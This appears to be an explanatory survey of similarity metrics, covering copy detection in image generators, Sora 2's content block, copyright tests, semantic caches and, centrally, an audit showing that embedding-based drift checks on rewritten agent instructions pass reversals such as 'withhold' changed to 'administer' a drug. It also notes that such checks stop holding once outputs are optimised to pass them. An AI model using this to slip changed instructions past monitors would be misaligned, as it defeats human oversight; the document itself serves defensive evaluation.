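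Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared SSCD with nine other ways of matching pictures. In one test, they cut an object or background out of a photograph, altered it and pasted it into another photograph. Each method then had to find the photograph it came from. In another test, each method had to find pictures of the same subject in a varied collection. A score of 100 means all the correct matches came first in the search results.

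| Network | Finding the source of a pasted object | Finding the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 67.0 | 31.4 |
| DINO (compared part by part) | 46.4 | 29.4 |
| CLIP | 20.4 | 62.1 |

CLIP was twice as good as SSCD at finding the same subject and much worse at finding a copied object. A filter that used CLIP would probably block a new photograph of a famous building and pass a collage that included part of somebody else's photograph.

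The researchers then generated 9,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, using captions from its training data, and searched 12 million training pictures for the closest match to each. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.9%, had an SSCD score above 0.5. Many of these contained an object or a background that also appeared in the matching picture. The true rate was probably higher, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data.

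They counted a picture as containing a copy if an object in it looked identical to one in a training picture, apart from small changes such as cropping. They left out similarity of style, which they considered too subjective and not usually an infringement. They said the degree of similarity needed was still subjective, and left readers to judge the examples.

A single similarity score for a whole picture can also miss copying in collages. Suppose a generator takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another. Somepalli and colleagues want the result to score as close to both photographs, but the triangle inequality makes that impossible if the photographs are far from each other. If the embeddings of the two photographs are perpendicular, no picture can have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with both. With five mutually perpendicular embeddings, the limit is 0.45, so a collage that drew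 equally on all five photographs would pass a filter that blocks only scores above 0.5.

To get around this, the researchers divided each DINO embedding into parts, compared the parts separately and kept the highest score. One copied object is then enough for a match, even if the rest of the picture differs. On Stable Diffusion's output, this method often flagged the same pictures that SSCD did, but it also found matches whose pixels were less similar.

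### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A second study, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), used 100,000 prompts written by real users, because captions from the training data might make copying more likely. It compared the output of a newer version of Stable Diffusion with about 400 million training pictures. Around 1.2% of the generated pictures scored above 0.5.

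Some of the 1,200 matches were false, so 1.2% isn't the rate of copying. The false matches included generated pictures with simple textures, pairs that shared a strong style, and some animated images. SSCD's training data was mostly real photographs, which may explain some of these errors. The search must also have missed some copies, and the researchers think 1.2% is probably too low. But they don't report how many of the 1,200 a person would call copies, so the study doesn't establish the rate of false blocks for a filter with this threshold.

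The first study had already shown how much scores depend on the subject. The researchers used another model to generate 1,000 pictures in each of 100 ImageNet categories. The highest scores against the training data came from theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, and categories whose training pictures resembled one another tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.6). Two pictures of a banana on a white background can look much alike even if neither was copied from the other. No score was above 0.65, and the researchers found very similar pictures but no exact copies among the closest matches.

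The problem is more serious when every picture shows the same kind of thing. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, trained generators on microscope images of five-day-old human embryos and wanted to be sure the output didn't reproduce patients' images. Earlier work on varied pictures had suggested treating an SSCD score above 0.6 as a sign of copying, but embryos look so alike that this threshold would have flagged many pictures that weren't copies. The researchers altered real images to see how the scores changed, compared generated images with their closest matches by eye, and raised the threshold to 0.85.

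This is a sensible way to set a threshold because it uses the kind of picture the check will process. But for each generator and setting, the researchers compared only 50 generated images with the training data. If 1% of a generator's output were copies, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time. The result makes frequent copying unlikely but can't rule out occasional copying, which still matters to any patient whose image is copied.

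A more elaborate metric still needs a threshold set by testing. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, note that thresholds for existing metrics vary between categories and kinds of picture. Their detector combines three embeddings, which describe a picture's local details, overall content and texture, and flags a pair as a copy if the combined cosine is above 0.938. They chose this threshold by testing many values on 200 copied pairs and 1,000 other pairs.

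Only about 25 of the copied pairs were near-exact. Most of the rest shared a style, which Somepalli and colleagues did not count as copying, so the two detectors are designed to flag different things. The other 1,000 pairs were also easy to distinguish from the copies, because each paired a generated picture with a random training picture from the same category. A working filter compares each output with the closest of perhaps millions of training pictures, which will usually look much more similar than a random one. A threshold that separates copies from random pairs may therefore block many original pictures in practice.

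### Recognisable without being copied

People can recognise a reference to a famous picture even in an image that reproduces none of it. Given only the title "The Dark Side of the Moon", image generators tend to draw the prism and rainbow from the Pink Floyd album cover instead of the moon. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, argue that a single copying score can't distinguish a new picture with a prism in it from a reproduction of the cover, and they measure reference and reproduction separately.

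The first score counts a reference as recognisable if the generated picture and the original have a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.7. The second uses another network, DINOv3, to compare each of 16 squares in the generated picture with all 16 squares of the original. A square counts as reused if its best match is above 0.6. If a model produces a recognisable reference in 60% of its pictures for a title, and reuses a quarter of the squares in those pictures, its combined score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.45. A high combined score means that the model often evokes the original without reproducing much of it.

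To test the second score, the researchers pasted a known share of one picture's squares into another. The score averaged 0.51 when half of the picture was copied and 0.27 when a quarter was copied. SSCD's scores for these partial copies were more scattered. The researchers made the copies out of squares, which favours a method that compares squares, but the test still supports the earlier point that whole-picture scores are a poor guide to how much of a picture is copied.

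They also collected 3,000 ratings from 300 people, who looked at generated pictures beside the originals. The recognition score matched the majority's answer on 91% of the 1,000 pairs. The reported error rates imply that answering yes for every pair would have matched the majority about 79% of the time. The reuse score correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of how much of the original they saw in the generated picture. The correlation was 0.84 for pictures with a lot of reuse and 0.68 for those with little, but only 0.35 for those in between. A filter's threshold is likely to fall in that middle range, because the clear cases are easy to pass or block.

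The researchers tested five generators on 767 titles of well-known paintings, albums, films and other works. For works with a single original image, Google's Imagen 4 produced recognisable references most often, in 62% of its pictures, and reused 28% of the squares in those pictures. Flux Schnell's rates were 40% and 11%. Only 12% to 27% of the references that a model evoked had a combined score above 0.8, so most recognisable references either involved a fair amount of reuse or were evoked only some of the time.

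Neither score determines whether a picture breaks a rule. A generator could draw a cartoon character in a new pose, with new colours and background. The reuse score might be near zero, and the picture would count as a successful transformation, but a rule against depicting the character would still forbid it.

### Sora 2's block on similar content

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with a social app, at the end of September 2025. In the first days, people used it to make videos of other companies' characters, including SpongeBob SquarePants and Pikachu. About a week later, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, the app was refusing many requests with a warning about "similarity to third-party content". It also refused requests for public-domain characters, including Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, and the reporter got the warning after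 asking for a video of Dracula in Paris.

How the block worked isn't public. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), released with the product, describes classifiers that examine the user's prompt and further checks on the finished video, including a model that reasons about OpenAI's content policies. It doesn't mention a check for similarity to other people's work. The app might have compared videos with stored pictures, looked for names in prompts, or used a model to judge each case. These methods would make different mistakes. For example, a list of names would block Dracula however original the video was, and would miss a famous character whom the user described without naming.

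Whether the refusals are false blocks depends on the rule. If the rule is to avoid resembling third-party content, a video of Dracula does break it, in the sense that somebody else invented him. If the rule is to avoid infringing copyright, the check must also establish whether the work is still protected, which can't be done by comparing pictures. Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh are harder cases than Dracula because their earliest versions are free to use in the United States but some later versions are not, and a generator asked for either character could produce a free or a protected version.

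OpenAI's card reports both types of error separately for other kinds of content, but not for similarity to third-party content. In tests with prompts designed to get past the safeguards, the final checks blocked 95.1% of videos that broke the rules on violence and passed 97.0% of harmless ones. Harmless videos are far more common in ordinary use. If 100 of every 10,000 videos broke the rules and the same rates applied, the checks would block about 95 of those and 297 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the blocked videos would be harmless.

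### What copyright law asks

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and copying can infringe it without being exact. Under a test known as substantial similarity, a court may have to decide whether a later work takes too much of an earlier work's protected expression. In the European Union, this can involve a story's characters, plot, narrative voice and arrangement of events, according to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026). Judges decide after the fact, case by case, and weigh factors such as the works' overall impression. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that courts also often ask how similar two works would seem to an "ordinary observer".

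This legal test relies on human judgments of similarity, but it includes steps that no similarity metric performs. The court has to set aside stock elements, such as a wise old mentor or a medieval kingdom with castles, because no author owns them. Two fantasy novels may share dozens of these and still not be similar in the legal sense. As in Goodman's luggage example, the answer depends on which properties count, and here the law defines which ones do.

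The law also permits some works that are very similar to existing ones. In the EU, a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and there are also exceptions for pastiche and quotation. An easily recognised parody is more likely to resemble the original closely, so a strict filter would tend to block the parodies that best evoke the original.

Copying may also happen before an output filter acts. Scharrenberg and Sun describe a Munich court's ruling in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation. The court held that a model which has memorised song lyrics contains a reproduction of them, and that the company running the model is responsible for that reproduction. By that reasoning, the model would still contain a copy even if a filter blocked every copied lyric in its output.

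### Automated tests of infringement

Judging whether AI made a picture is different from judging whether the picture copies another, which is the question in a copyright case. Mukherjee and Chang argue that courts can no longer rely on human observers, because people can hardly tell AI-generated art from human art. They cite an experiment in which people were right about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But someone who can't tell whether a person or a machine painted a picture of a cottage may still see immediately that it reproduces another picture.

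Their alternative compares collections of works instead of single works. The software computes an embedding for each work in two groups, such as a generator's pictures and a set of human ones, and measures how far apart the two groups are. It then shuffles the works between the groups many times, measuring the distance again each time. If the real grouping gives a bigger difference than almost all the shuffled ones, the two sources probably produce different kinds of work. In tests on handwritten digits, patent abstracts and art, the method could often detect a difference with five to ten pictures, or seven to twenty texts, per group.

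These tests confirmed that the method can tell two sources apart. Mukherjee and Chang also treat the difference between AI and human art as evidence that generators mostly don't repeat their training data. But a generator that copied every picture and gave each copy a blue tint would also produce a distinct group, provided the embedding registered the tint. The test is even less informative about occasional copying, since a generator with its own style could reproduce one picture in every 100 and still come out as distinct. The researchers accept that a model may sometimes reproduce memorised work, and they say their method addresses a factual question and doesn't settle the legal one.

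Scharrenberg and Sun follow a court's approach more closely. Their system, PSALM, has a language model compare two texts in ten respects. Six cover similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. The other four cover the possible defences of parody, pastiche, quotation and the use of stock elements. For each respect, the model answers several narrower questions and then picks one of five levels, from clearly different to nearly identical. The researchers based the questions on case law and literary theory, and weighted each one by their own judgment.

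Scharrenberg and Sun validated PSALM on 50 pairs of texts that they had written themselves, one pair for each of the five levels in each of the ten respects. The system scored every pair five times. In each respect, at least 92% of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended one on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest errors were for pastiche and for similarity between characters, the respect that matters most to a rule about protected characters. The model can therefore apply the researchers' scale consistently to clear examples, but the test doesn't show that the scale matches the law, because no judge or copyright expert scored the texts and none of the pairs came from a court case. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to test the link between the scores and infringement.

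Scharrenberg and Sun report that AIStorySimilarity, a 2024 tool that compares stories by plot, character and theme, correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with human annotations of plot and character. But the annotators judged how similar the stories were, not whether one infringed the rights in another.

The researchers also used PSALM to test whether unlearning, a technique for removing texts from a trained model, had worked. They trained a small Llama model on about 500 passages of old Dutch literature in modern translation until it reproduced them almost word for word, then used unlearning to remove about 130 of the passages. The model stopped producing exact copies of these, and the BLEU scores fell from nearly 1 to between 0.15 and 0.20, so a filter for copied wording would have found little to block. But the output still scored about 0.25 to 0.35 on PSALM for writing style and narrative voice,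 compared with averages of 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch before any of this training. PSALM also rated a few individual outputs as very similar to the original in their characters or fictional world.

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that some imprint of the books remained. They may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the remaining similarity could have come from the prompts. They gave the untrained model general themes to write about, while the prompts for the other models described particular scenes from the books, including characters and events.

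## Can a similarity threshold tell whether an instruction has been changed?

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often work from rewritten instructions. A check for drift in these rewrites works only if its score depends on what the instruction tells the agent to do. Whether it does is a question of construct validity.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, the property someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the quantity they compute. One of their examples is software used in US healthcare to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were for patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected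 were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong quantity to predict.

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree that researchers establish with several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received little attention in the evaluation of AI systems.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new psychological test needs evidence of both convergent validity, meaning that its scores agree with independent measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that they don't agree too closely with measures of different traits. Their classic example of a failed test is one of social intelligence that another psychologist examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for names and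 faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, had an average correlation of only 0.28 with one another, but 0.36 with three parts of a test of general mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think that the social test measured a separate ability.

A text metric's correlation with people's similarity ratings is convergent evidence that it measures similarity. A drift check also needs discriminant evidence that the metric isn't mostly measuring how many words the sentences share, because a metric that did so could still agree with people about ordinary sentence pairs.

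### The Proxy Presumption

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise a common habit in research on text. Researchers compute a geometric property of embeddings, usually cosine similarity, and treat it as a direct measure of a concept such as novelty or bias. But an embedding also reflects a text's topic, style and length. Suppose, as a simplification, that one part of each embedding, c, holds the concept and the rest, z, holds everything else. The cosine between two texts is then

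cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

Suppose an instruction's embedding is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, c for what the instruction tells someone to do and z for its wording. If z is much longer than c, the wording largely determines the cosine similarity between two instructions. For example, let c have length 1 and z have length 3. A reversal in almost the same words has the opposite c and nearly the same z, so its cosine with the original is about (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. A restatement in completely different words has the same c and a perpendicular z, so its cosine is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. Any threshold that passes the restatement also passes the reversal, even though the embeddings perfectly represent the difference between them.

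The team examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven gave good evidence that their measure was stable. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from factors such as topic and style, though eleven gave partial evidence of this, for example by balancing the topics in their data. The counts rest on the team's own reading of the papers, and the team suggests that independent raters should repeat that reading.

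They also ran a discriminant test on a score for how likely an online comment is to express gratitude. Features meant to represent the comment's topic accounted for 78% of the variation in the score. But those features also captured some of the gratitude itself, because the researchers derived them from the words in each comment and people usually express gratitude by writing "thanks". The result therefore doesn't show that the score mainly measures topic. A clearer test would vary the topic while keeping the level of gratitude the same.

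A score can predict people's answers without measuring the concept itself. Li, Yu and colleagues argue that even a correlation of 0.7 could come entirely from a confounder, a second factor that happens to vary with the concept. The score would then stop working wherever the two no longer vary together.

### Separating wording from meaning

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, published in August 2026, Scott Frias tested whether drift checks and similar tools have this problem. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured shared wording with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. In his collection, natural reversals had an index of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

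Natural reversals differ from natural restatements in both meaning and wording, so comparing them can't show which of the two a metric responds to. Frias therefore used a two-by-two design, with four variants of each original. The table gives invented examples for the instruction "Encrypt all customer records before the nightly backup."

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Encrypt all client records before the nightly backup. | Make people's personal data unreadable, then run each evening's copy. |
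| Opposite decision | Decrypt all customer records before the nightly backup. | Leave people's personal data readable, then run each evening's copy. |

Both sentences in the close column have a Jaccard index of 0.78 with the original, and both in the distant column have an index of 0. Comparing two sentences in the same column therefore holds the amount of shared wording constant. Comparing only "Decrypt all customer records" with "Make people's personal data unreadable" would be misleading, because they share different amounts of wording with the original.

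Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on a collection of 80 pairs, with ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to tell whether a rewrite preserved a constraint.

He measured their performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a drift check, the curve plots the share of faithful pairs that pass against the share of reversed pairs that pass, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area is the probability that a random faithful pair scores higher than a random reversed one. Suppose two faithful pairs score 0.90 and 0.80, and two reversed pairs score 0.85 and 0.70. The faithful pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

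A perfect metric has an AUROC of 1. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* explains that a metric that gives every pair the same score produces a diagonal line. The area under that line is 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the metric almost always ranks the reversal above the faithful rewrite.

In the misleading comparison, the AUROC was exactly 0 for 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 for the other five. In the balanced comparison, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.815, so much of their apparent failure to detect reversals came from the design of the test. When reversals and paraphrases both had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, the two strongest configurations reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

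These results qualify the earlier finding that negation barely moves an embedding. A reversal moves it much less than a full restatement does, but when Frias kept the amount of shared wording constant, the reversal moved it further in 29 of 36 comparisons. He had also overlooked shared wording at first, and one of his early headline claims was that reversals moved embeddings less than restatements did in all 180 cases. The count was correct, but the reversals shared far more words with the originals, so he dropped the claim that it showed a weakness of the embeddings.

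All nine configurations distinguished close wording from distant wording almost perfectly (0.975 to 1.000), partly because the study's design made the two so different. In deciding whether an instruction had been changed, the configuration from a working product did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

### From ranking to a decision

A metric with a high AUROC can still make a useless check if its threshold is badly set. If every faithful rewrite scores 0.95 and every reversal 0.90, the AUROC is 1, but a check with a threshold of 0.80 passes them all. Balanced accuracy measures the check's decisions by averaging the share of harmful edits it blocks and the share of faithful edits it passes. A check that passes everything scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin would on average.

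Frias tested five thresholds, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, that he found in existing software or a vendor's recommendation. Across all configurations and both tasks, balanced accuracy never exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%. No single threshold suited every kind of pair, because the best thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the configuration and task.

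Semantic caches, which reuse stored answers to similar questions, have a related problem. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, and that the best threshold varies widely between embeddings.

One of the five thresholds, 0.8, is the default in the answer-grading tool of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The tool compares the embedding of an answer with that of a reference answer. In an example from its documentation, *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against "The sky is blue". That passes the example's threshold of 0.6 and would also pass at 0.8. The documentation includes a warning that a high score doesn't always mean a correct answer, since the score mainly captures relevance.

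In Frias's tests, the tool accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers at its default threshold, depending on the embedding model, and its balanced accuracy was 51% to 59%. He also tested a filter from LangChain, another toolkit, which removes documents as redundant if their similarity is above 0.95. When two documents disagreed, the filter removed one of them 20% to 90% of the time.

### A drift check that passed everything

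Frias also audited a drift check from a working system. The check blocked a rewrite if its cosine similarity with the original was below 0.60. It passed all 15 faithful rewrites he gave it, but also all 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction. One of those edits scored 0.9608 even though it told staff to "administer" a study drug to participants with chest tightness, where the original had said to "withhold" it.

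The threshold was too low, because the harmful edits all scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. But raising it would not have separated them from the faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test answers, balanced accuracy stayed below 58%.

On the larger of the two sets of edits, the AUROC was 0.27, so harmful edits usually scored higher than faithful ones. Reversing the rule to block high scores would not solve this, because an exact copy of the original has the highest possible score and would be blocked first.

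Weakened obligations and changed quantities were harder to detect than negations. For edits that weakened an obligation, such as changing "must" to "should", the AUROC was 0 on one set and 0.125 on the other. For changes to quantities and units, it was 0.16 and 0.07. For negations and deleted constraints, it was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to guessing. Each figure rests on only a few edits, but the result for quantities fits Opitz and Michail's finding that embedding models are poor at comparing physical quantities.

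### Three repairs that didn't carry over

Frias then tested three obvious repairs. The first switched to the embedding model that had done best in the balanced comparison. The second gave the check both the cosine and the Jaccard index, so that it could allow for shared wording. The third replaced the metric with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. He tried each repair on the project's original edits and on a second set, which a separate AI session had written without access to the first set or the code.

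| Repair | Measure | Original edits | Separately written edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine and shared wording | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Model trained to detect contradictions | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the second repair would reach at least 0.70 on the separately written edits. The repair did well on the original set, where faithful rewrites shared fewer words with the instruction (an average index of 0.33) than harmful edits did (0.65). In the second set, the index for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so word overlap was no longer a reliable clue. A developer who tested the repair only on the original edits would have had good reason to adopt it, which is why it matters how a score predicts people's answers.

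The second set had only ten faithful rewrites, so these figures are uncertain. For the third repair, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71. The results don't rule out a modest benefit from any of the repairs, but they show that good results on one writer's edits may not carry over to another's.

### Does the problem extend beyond one audit?

The audit is small, with one author and one deployed system. Each cell of the two-by-two design has ten pairs per task, and one annotator labelled them. An AI model wrote the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and no independent researcher has repeated the work. The comparisons between embedding models are therefore tentative. The drift check result is more secure, because a check that caught even 10% of such edits would be very unlikely to miss 56 in a row.

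Larger experiments on semantic caches suggest that the problem isn't limited to these texts. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) ran about 210,000 requests from two public collections through a cache. The last column of the table shows wrong answers as a share of all answers that came from the cache.

| Requests | Threshold | Answered from cache (%) | Answered wrongly from cache (%) | Share of cached answers that were wrong (%) |
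|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 11 |
| Chatbot | 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Search | 0.80 | 85.6 | 34.3 | 40 |
| Search | 0.99 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 13 |

Part of the improvement at the higher threshold came from using the cache less. Of the answers the cache still returned, 7% and 13% were wrong. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers found that the collections' labels were often unreliable for very similar requests.

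Xin and Abouelseoud added a second model, which read each new request together with the stored answer when the similarity was in a middle range. An off-the-shelf model did slightly better than a plain threshold on chatbot requests but worse on search queries. After training on borderline matches from the same collection, it beat the plain threshold in all 18 comparisons across three collections.

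This is more encouraging than Frias's attempts at repair, but the test was easier in one respect, because the training and test requests came from the same collection, with the test requests arriving later. On customer-support messages spanning several years, in which the base rate drifted, the extra training made the model worse.

### What a test has to report

The four software test suites that Frias examined contained no pair of texts that shared their wording but called for different decisions. A useful test of a drift check needs such pairs, faithful rewrites in completely different words, and some examples from people who didn't build the check. A report of the results should name the embedding model and the threshold, state how much wording the pairs share, and count false passes and false blocks separately for each kind of edit.

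It should also give the exact question that people answered. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. The team instead asked people how far they agreed that an edit preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

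One study examined two programs that try to fool text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. Both programs already used an embedding threshold to reject words that were too different, but people gave their edits average ratings of 3.28 and 2.70 for preserving meaning, below the researchers' minimum of 4. Stricter similarity thresholds produced edits that preserved meaning better, but together with a grammar check they cut one program's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

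This may be consistent with Frias's finding that no threshold worked well. The programs only swapped individual words, so the amount of shared wording probably varied much less than it does between a reversal and a full restatement. A threshold may therefore be more useful for a check that handles only one narrow kind of edit.

### How many alarms are real?

As with Sora 2's video checks, most of a drift check's alarms can be false if harmful edits are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, demonstrated this for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are right is

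hd / [hd + (1 − h)f]

where h is the share of edits that are harmful (the base rate), d the share of harmful edits that cause an alarm, and f the share of harmless edits that do.

Suppose a drift check catches 95% of harmful edits and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of all edits are harmful. Out of 10,000 edits, 100 are harmful and cause 95 alarms. The other 9,900 cause 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are for harmful edits. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

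Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this problem, because it gives harmful and harmless edits equal weight however rare either is. It is 95% in this example and would still be 95% if a fifth of all edits were harmful, even though about 83% of alarms would then be correct. A developer therefore also has to estimate how often edits are harmful in actual use.

In Axelsson's example, a network produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 but also flagged one in every 1,000 harmless entries, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected the person handling the alarms to soon learn to ignore them all.

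### What no failures in 300 tests means

A drift check that misses 1% of harmful edits still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of blocking all 300 in a test. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. After 300 tests without a failure, that limit is 1%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tests.

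The drift check raised no false alarms on Frias's 15 faithful rewrites. That sample is too small for the shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 18% on the false alarm rate. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the check would rarely raise false alarms on other faithful rewrites.

The limit of 1% also assumes that the 300 edits are independent and typical of those in actual use. Ten slight variations on each of 30 edits provide less evidence than 300 separate edits. If all 300 are negations, the result sets no limit on how often the check misses a changed dose. If a tenth of the harmful edits in actual use change a dose and the check misses all of those, it misses at least 10% of harmful edits, even though it caught all 300 in the test. The limit stops applying once a developer trains a generator against the check or searches for outputs that pass it, because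 the generator's edits are then no longer like the ones in the test.

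## Can a metric be trained to judge similarity as people do?

LPIPS and DreamSim were both trained on people's answers, but each on only one kind of question about one kind of picture. Researchers have since trained metrics on a wider range of pictures, on questions that name an aspect such as colour or pose, and on rankings by the people who use the metric.

Human similarity judgments are slow and expensive to collect. AligNet, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind and several other institutions published in 2025, trains a network to match human judgments, then uses it to produce millions of simulated ones.

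### A teacher fitted to human choices

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* starts with SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about the objects in THINGS. It keeps the network fixed and learns a transformation of the network's embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, where the matrix W reweights and mixes the dimensions and b shifts them. A penalty on W preserves most of the original neighbourhoods, so two breeds of dog stay close together.

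To fit people's choices, the software has to turn similarities between pairs into a probability for each picture. For pictures i, j and k,

P(k is the odd one out) = e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) / [e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) + e^(sᵢₖ/τ) + e^(sⱼₖ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences matter. This is called a softmax. Suppose a lizard and a dog have a similarity of 0.8, the lizard and a cactus 0.3, and the dog and the cactus 0.2. With τ = 0.2, the cactus is the odd one out with a probability of 88%. With τ = 0.5, the probability is only 60%.

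A single answer to a triplet doesn't show how divided people are about it, so the team used a statistical model to estimate, from the answers to all the triplets, how likely people were to choose each picture. They then fitted the transformation to those probabilities, which raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is about 66.7%.

The researchers then used distillation, in which the transformed network served as a teacher for other networks, the students. They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters and made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's three probabilities for each triplet served as synthetic labels, and training reduced the KL divergence between these and each student's own probabilities. A further penalty kept the students' weights close to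 their original values.

The teacher model labeled the ten million triplets and no person judged them, so the student models can reproduce its mistakes. The teacher had learned from only one picture of each of 1,854 objects.

### Scoring above the agreement between people

The team tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out answers it collected from 473 people. The table gives the range of accuracy across the networks.

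| Triplet | Before AligNet (%) | After AligNet (%) | Agreement between people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (three different categories) | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine (three pictures from one category) | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary (two from one category, one from another) | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

On coarse triplets, every student scored higher than people did, which is possible because the two scores are calculated differently. Five people judged each triplet. Each person's answer is compared with the most common answer among the other four, while a student's answer is compared with the most common answer among all five. Suppose three people chose the cactus, one the dog and one the lizard. The three who chose the cactus match the most common answer among the others and the other two don't, so the human score is 60%. A student that chose the cactus would score 100%.

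The 62% is therefore not a noise ceiling, and the students still disagreed with the majority on about a third of coarse triplets. Five different people might have produced a different majority on some of those triplets. A model can also beat the human figure without being trained on human similarity judgments. On boundary triplets, an ordinary ImageNet classifier scored 94% before AligNet, compared with 89% for people.

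The gains on fine triplets were smaller. The best network, an early version of DINO, already scored 62.9% before AligNet, and no network scored higher afterwards.

The student networks' uncertainty also became a better guide to which questions people find hard. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times was at most 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 afterwards. An automated check could use this uncertainty to send doubtful cases to a person.

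AligNet helped with other tasks too. When networks had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that tend to fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These improvements may not help a filter for copied pictures. Before AligNet training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruit, apparently because of texture, colour or background. The training moved the lizards closer to other animals and generally pulled pictures from the same category together. A copy filter has to distinguish a copied photograph of a banana from a new photograph of a different banana, and pulling all banana pictures together could make that harder.

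### Asking about one aspect

AligNet still gives each pair of pictures a single similarity score, whichever aspect someone wants to compare. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* introduces TPIPS, a metric that takes two pictures and a written aspect, such as "dog pose", and scores how similar the pictures are in that aspect.

Suppose one picture shows a golden retriever lying in the sun among green trees, another shows it sitting under a cloudy sky among green trees, and a third shows it sitting in the sun among autumn trees. The first picture is the odd one out if we compare pose, the second if we compare lighting, and the third if we compare the trees. LPIPS would give the same answer for all three comparisons, so it could be right about only one of them.

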